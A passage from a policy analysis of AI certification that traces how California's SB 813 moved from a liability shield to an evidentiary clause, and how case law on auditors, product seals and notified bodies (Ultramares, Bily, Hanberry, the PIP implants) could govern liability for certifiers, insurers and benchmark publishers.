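Supporters can reply that the agency may still add such requirements, and that the law tells it to consider existing standards and align with them where practicable. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, called the two California bills "a thoughtful and durable framework" in June, before the final amendments. But the agency could also set low requirements, and a strict accreditation rule could leave it with hardly any applicants, since few laboratories are accredited to test AI. It could avoid this shortage by approving an organisation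 only for a named test that the organisation has validated. A laboratory might then be approved to measure how well systems read leases, but not to assess cyberattacks.

Instead of state designation, the Alliance recommends international standards, risk-management programmes and impact assessments, in which a company examines the possible effects of its own system. Impact assessments can help a careful company find problems early, but they are less useful to a buyer or regulator who has reason to doubt the company's word. International standards would help more with the Alliance's concern that states might develop different rules. A laboratory approved in California may have to apply again in Virginia, whereas a kettle maker can use one test report in many countries.

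The FRONTIER Act would deal with such differences by barring states from imposing their own audit and verification duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors name Illinois's law as one they want to displace. Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, called the FRONTIER Act "the most complete federal framework yet" for independent verification of AI.

A single federal system would be simpler for developers, but the requirement to retain an IVO would start only after the Under Secretary had licensed one with the capacity to do the work. If no qualified organisation applied, the largest developers would still need yearly compliance audits, but nobody would have to assess whether their precautions were adequate, and states could not require such an assessment themselves.

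## Liability for a wrong certificate

Withdrawing an assessor's approval does not compensate people who have already relied on a bad certificate. Their compensation depends on two separate legal questions: whether the certificate protects the developer from their claims, and whether the certifier is liable for its own mistakes. If the developer is protected and the certifier isn't liable, the people who relied on the certificate bear the loss. The first version of California's SB 813 would have come close to that result.

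### From a shield to a piece of evidence

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) originally made certification an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the claimant alleges is true. The defence covered personal injury and property damage if the AI system held a certificate from a state-designated body at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

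The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, objected that the bill's liability protection would also cover companies that merely used a certified system. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, and the certifier would risk only the loss of its designation.

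The bill's author then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which would have helped only developers. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). That version stalled in committee on 23 May 2025 (Plural Policy, a legislation tracker). Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the bill's sponsor Fathom, said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would offer a different type of legal protection.

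By January 2026, the bill summary in a Senate floor analysis no longer included the presumption. The trade group TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it included a liability shield, now complained that the bill lacked clear incentives. The present wording began as a committee amendment in July, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

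| Version of SB 813 | Effect in court | What an injured person would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate defeats the claim | Prove intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | A certificate creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Produce evidence against the presumption |
| January 2026 | No stated effect | Prove an ordinary claim |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" | Prove an ordinary claim, in which either side may point to the audit |

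The enacted clause, as published by GovBuddy, concerns the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified through the law. It doesn't require the developer to have passed, so an injured person could use a bad result against the developer. The July wording referred to an audit "on the system or model", but the final text omits those words, so a developer might argue that an audit of its procedures counts even if nobody tested the system that caused the harm. A court could still give such an audit little weight.

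The clause may not change much. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original shield partly because, it said, courts could already consider whether a company followed reasonable safety standards.

### Would a shield make AI safer?

The best argument for a liability shield is that certification under SB 813 is voluntary, so developers need a reason to pay for it. The bill's 2025 findings stated that legal safeguards encourage responsible development and that a lower risk of lawsuits encourages investment. A certifier could also require more care than negligence law does, and could give developers its requirements before anyone gets hurt.

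The main argument against a liability shield is that it protects the developer even if the test was weak. Suppose a developer expects to pay an average of $100,000 a year in damages, and a safety measure costing $30,000 a year would halve that. Without a shield, the measure saves the developer $50,000 a year, so it is worth adopting. With a complete shield, it saves nothing, and a developer that cares only about money will adopt it only if the certifier requires it. Even a presumption in the developer's favor could change the decision. If the presumption defeated half of all valid claims, the measure would save only $25,000 a year, less than it costs.

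A liability shield makes the developer's precautions depend largely on the certifier's test. This could improve safety if the test is demanding, but the Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business have an incentive to lower their standards. As long as developers choose and pay their own assessors, the enacted clause seems safer than a shield because it lets a court consider how good the audit was.

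The Business Software Alliance worries that even the enacted clause will create an expectation that companies get voluntary audits. If most developers get one, a claimant's lawyer will ask why the defendant did not. Under SB 813, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. The Alliance also wanted the law to say that lacking an audit cannot by itself prove negligence, but the final text does not say so.

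Supporters of certification may welcome this pressure, since it creates demand without taking away anyone's right to sue. The Alliance's other complaint, that the law doesn't explain how a standard becomes "identified", is harder to answer. Without that explanation, a developer can't be sure in advance which audits will count.

### Who can sue the certifier?

SB 813 does not specify when an assessor must compensate people who relied on its work. Industry groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in a letter on the companion bill AB 1405 that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. For now, the answer comes mostly from older cases about accountants and product seals.

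The usual claim is negligent misrepresentation, which *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (California Court of Appeal, 1989) defines as making a false statement that one honestly believes but has no reasonable ground to believe. The claimant must also have relied on the statement and been harmed as a result. A wrong certificate is therefore not enough to make a laboratory liable. Even a strict guard-band rule lets a few undeserving systems pass by chance, and a laboratory that did everything properly would not be negligent in certifying them.

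The certifier's client can sue for breach of contract if a certificate is wrong, but the client is normally the developer, who wanted the system to pass. A buyer who relied on the certificate has no contract with the certifier. Courts have disagreed about whether third parties like this buyer can recover money they lost.

*Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1931, concerned a balance sheet that the accountants at Touche had certified for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. The balance sheet showed a net worth of just over $1 million, but the company was insolvent and its managers had falsified the books. Touche supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. Ultramares relied on a copy to make a series of loans, including three in December 1924 totalling $165,000. Stern went bankrupt the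 following month.

The court rejected the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that accountants would otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", as quoted in EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*. The accountants could still be liable for fraud, and the court allowed gross negligence to count as evidence of it.

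The same court had ruled for an outsider in 1922, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*. A seller of beans had hired public weighers, whose certificate overstated the weight, and the buyer overpaid. The weighers knew that this buyer would use the certificate to calculate the price of this sale, so they owed the buyer a duty of care.

California briefly let anyone sue an accountant if their reliance was reasonably foreseeable. The California Supreme Court ended this in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). An auditor now owes a general duty of care only to its client, but can be liable for negligent misrepresentation to people who rely on the report in a transaction that the auditor intended to influence. The California Court of Appeal noted in *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998) that wide circulation of a report does not by itself extend this liability.

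Cardozo's concern applies to AI too. If a certifier charges $50,000 to test the lease reader, and 400 property firms each lose $20,000 by relying on the certificate, their losses total $8 million, 160 times the fee. Certifiers facing that risk might charge far more or refuse the work.

But a testing laboratory is in some ways more like the weigher than the accountant. According to a court decision reproduced in Harvard's *B. Economic Harm*, one reason for protecting auditors is that they work from information supplied by the client, who keeps primary control of the financial reporting. A laboratory that writes its own lease questions and marks the answers produces its own evidence, while an auditor who reviews a developer's policies under ISO/IEC 42001 depends much more on what the developer provides. It would make sense for courts to hold the laboratory to a wider duty, but no leading case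 has settled this for AI certificates.

The property firm can improve its position before it buys by getting the laboratory to confirm in writing that the firm may rely on the certificate for this purchase. With that confirmation, the firm is more like the buyer of the beans. The laboratory could charge for the confirmation and agree on a limit to its liability, so it would know roughly how much it might have to pay and to whom.

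### Slippery shoes and certified chickens

Courts treat claims for physical injury more favorably than claims for lost money. In March 1966, Zayda Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, and the same day she slipped on a vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. The shoes carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal, and its publisher, Hearst, told readers that it satisfied itself that products advertised in the magazine were "good ones".

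In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed a claim for negligent misrepresentation to proceed against Hearst, which had given its Good Housekeeping seal to shoes that Hanberry said had injured her. Hearst had no contract with Hanberry, but it had lent its reputation to the shoes for its own profit, so it had to take ordinary care in issuing the seal. The seal promised only a refund or replacement, but that did not limit a claim for injury. The court assumed the alleged facts were true and did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

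The court also refused to make Hearst liable without fault. At most, the seal implied that Hearst had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory. Hearst had not promised that every pair was free of manufacturing defects. A laboratory that tests AI systems could use the same argument if it tested one version and the vendor supplied a defective copy.

Carol Leining paid extra for chicken labelled "American Humane Certified", then alleged that the birds had lived no better than other farmed chickens. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc* (2021), the California Court of Appeal rejected her claim against the certifier because *Hanberry* requires physical injury and she had suffered none. Federal law blocked her claims against the producer because the government had approved the label.

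The law firm Severson explains that *Leining* recognised two kinds of negligent misrepresentation claim, one for physical harm from an endorsed product and one for information given for a business purpose. The second kind limits who can sue in much the same way as *Bily* does. Most buyers of a capability certificate would need the second kind, because an AI system that is worse than promised usually causes them financial loss rather than physical harm.

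### The certified breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body under EU law, had approved the company's quality system and the design of the implants. PIP went into liquidation in 2010, so many of the women affected sought damages from TÜV Rheinland.

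Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received the implants in Germany in 2008, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the directive then in force to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all necessary steps to fulfil their duties. National law would decide whether patients could claim damages for a breach.

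In later judgments, German and French courts reached different results over the same implants, although they considered different claims and evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing had put TÜV Rheinland on notice. In another case in 2020, it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In 2018, France's highest civil court overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent.

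If courts took a similar approach to AI, a certifier that received credible reports of errors could not wait for the next scheduled test. Its position would be harder to defend than TÜV Rheinland's in one respect, because by issuing a capability certificate it would have claimed to measure the product itself.

The EU's newer medical-device rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability, which makes a successful claimant more likely to be paid.

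### The lease reader fails twice

Suppose the lease reader's certificate covers version 1.0 on typed English office leases. In January the property firm uploads a scanned lease, which the certificate doesn't cover. The system gives the wrong date for ending the lease early, and the firm has to pay another year's rent. In March the vendor installs a new model without telling the certifier or the firm, but keeps advertising the certificate. The updated system makes the same mistake on a typed lease.

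Under rules like California's, the claims would probably look like this.

| Claim | January: scanned lease | March: typed lease after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Firm against vendor | Depends on the contract and on what the vendor said about scanned leases | Stronger, because the vendor advertised a certificate for a different version |
| Firm against certifier | Weak, because the certificate did not cover scanned leases | Possible if the certifier carelessly left the certificate in force and meant this firm to rely on it |
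| Vendor against certifier | No obvious claim | Weak, because the vendor made the change |
| Certifier against vendor | Possible if the vendor misstated the scope | Possible if the contract required notice of updates |

*Yanase* supports the certifier in January. A motel guest was shot dead after choosing the motel from an Automobile Club guidebook, and the claim failed because the guidebook contained no statement about the safety of the neighbourhood. A certifier that wrote "certified AI" in large letters and put the limits in an appendix would have a weaker defence than one whose certificate specified typed office leases in its title.

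In March, the vendor's best defence may be its contract with the firm, since software contracts often cap damages. The certificate would not help it much. An audit of version 1.0 might be relevant under SB 813, but it is poor evidence that the vendor took care in releasing an uncertified version. Under the 2025 drafts, the two sides would have argued about whether the updated system still counted as certified at the time of the injury. Those drafts would have required certifiers to set technical thresholds for when an update needed a new certificate.

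The certifier would face a greater risk of liability if it had promised periodic checks, found in March that the success rate had fallen, and left the certificate on its public register. Its original statement about version 1.0 might still be true, but the certifier would be letting people believe the certificate covered the current product.

One wrong answer would not prove that the original certificate was false, because a system that answers 90% of questions correctly still gets one in ten wrong. The firm would need a larger sample of version 1.0's work within the certified conditions. If it checked 300 independent answers and found 54 wrong, the success rate would be 82%, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 86%. That would be good evidence that the system fell short of 90% on the firm's leases. The firm would still have to show that the laboratory had been careless, for example that it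 had never checked its marking software against expert markers.

Someone who is physically injured might also have a claim, even if they never saw the certificate. Suppose the lease reader wrongly reports that the tenant has to repair a staircase, so the firm does nothing and a visitor falls. The rule behind *Hanberry* also covers people whom the certifier should expect to be endangered by someone else's reliance on its statement. A court might decide that a certifier of lease-reading software could not have expected this accident. It would be easier to argue that a certifier of software that sets drug doses should have expected a patient to be injured.

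### New EU rules from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

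Under the new directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective considers the applicable safety requirements, among other things. A safety certificate can therefore help a manufacturer but does not automatically defeat a claim. If the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court presumes the product was defective. A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update under the manufacturer's control.

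The directive would not help the property firm recover its rent. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property and data used only for work, as well as purely financial losses. The visitor who fell could try to claim from the vendor, but would have to persuade the court that a defect in the software caused the fall.

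Certifiers are not on the directive's list of liable businesses, so claims against them will still depend on national law, as in the PIP cases. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Insurance tied to a certificate

Insurance can pay for a loss without proof that the certifier was careless. Walsh (2026) reports in *We now have the AI benchmarking tools, but are they enough?* that the startup AIUC developed AIUC-1, its certificate for AI agents, with Lloyd's of London and other large insurers. Insurers can use the results when they assess an agent's risk. The policy still has to cover the actual loss and the version of the agent in use, so the property firm can't assume it is insured just because the agent has a certificate.

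Like Zeltser, Walsh sees a conflict of interest in AIUC's combination of roles, and warns that pressure to close large insurance deals could make it more lenient. AIUC answers that bad certificates would cost it money, but the strength of that argument depends partly on how much of the risk it keeps.

Suppose a certifier charges $40,000 a year to insure an agent it certifies. A good agent has a 2% annual chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a bad one has a 5% chance. If the certifier keeps all the risk, it expects to make $20,000 a year on the good agent and lose $10,000 on the bad one, before other costs. If it instead keeps a tenth of the premium and risk, and passes the rest to other insurers for a 20% commission, it expects to lose $1,000 on its share of the bad agent but earns $7,200 in commission. It then makes money by certifying either agent. Buyers would therefore need to know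 how the certifier shares the risk before treating its insurance as proof of a careful test.

Having one company issue both the certificate and the insurance policy may also weaken the threat of a lawsuit. After paying a claim, an insurer can often take over the insured company's right to sue whoever caused the loss. An independent insurer might use that right against a careless certifier, but an insurer that had issued the certificate would have no reason to sue itself.

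### Open benchmarks promise buyers nothing

Unlike certifiers, people who publish an open benchmark usually don't state that any particular product is good enough to buy. They often don't know who will use the results or for what. The licence for HumanEval, a public programming test, provides it "as is", without any warranty.

A court would probably see little resemblance between a benchmark publisher and the publisher in *Hanberry*, which had put its own seal on the shoes. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal distinguished *Hanberry* on that ground and dismissed a reader's claim against a magazine over a product advertised in it. A benchmark publisher does even less to promote a product, because it usually doesn't advertise one.

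A company that chose a coding tool by its score on SWE-bench Verified, which has many faulty tasks, would have little chance of recovering its money from the benchmark's publishers. This is a disadvantage for buyers, but if publishers were liable for every purchase based on a score, few university groups could afford to release a benchmark.

A developer that advertises a benchmark score is making its own claim and can be liable if the claim is misleading. For example, a buyer might have a case if the developer presented an experimental version's score as the score of the product on sale, and the buyer lost money by relying on it.

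The benchmark's publisher would move closer to Hearst's position if it charged developers for a badge and told buyers that products carrying it were reliable. The ARC Prize Foundation's badge has no pass mark, so it does not go that far. The foundation could be liable for a careless statement about the test, but a buyer could hardly claim that the badge guaranteed the model was good enough for the job.
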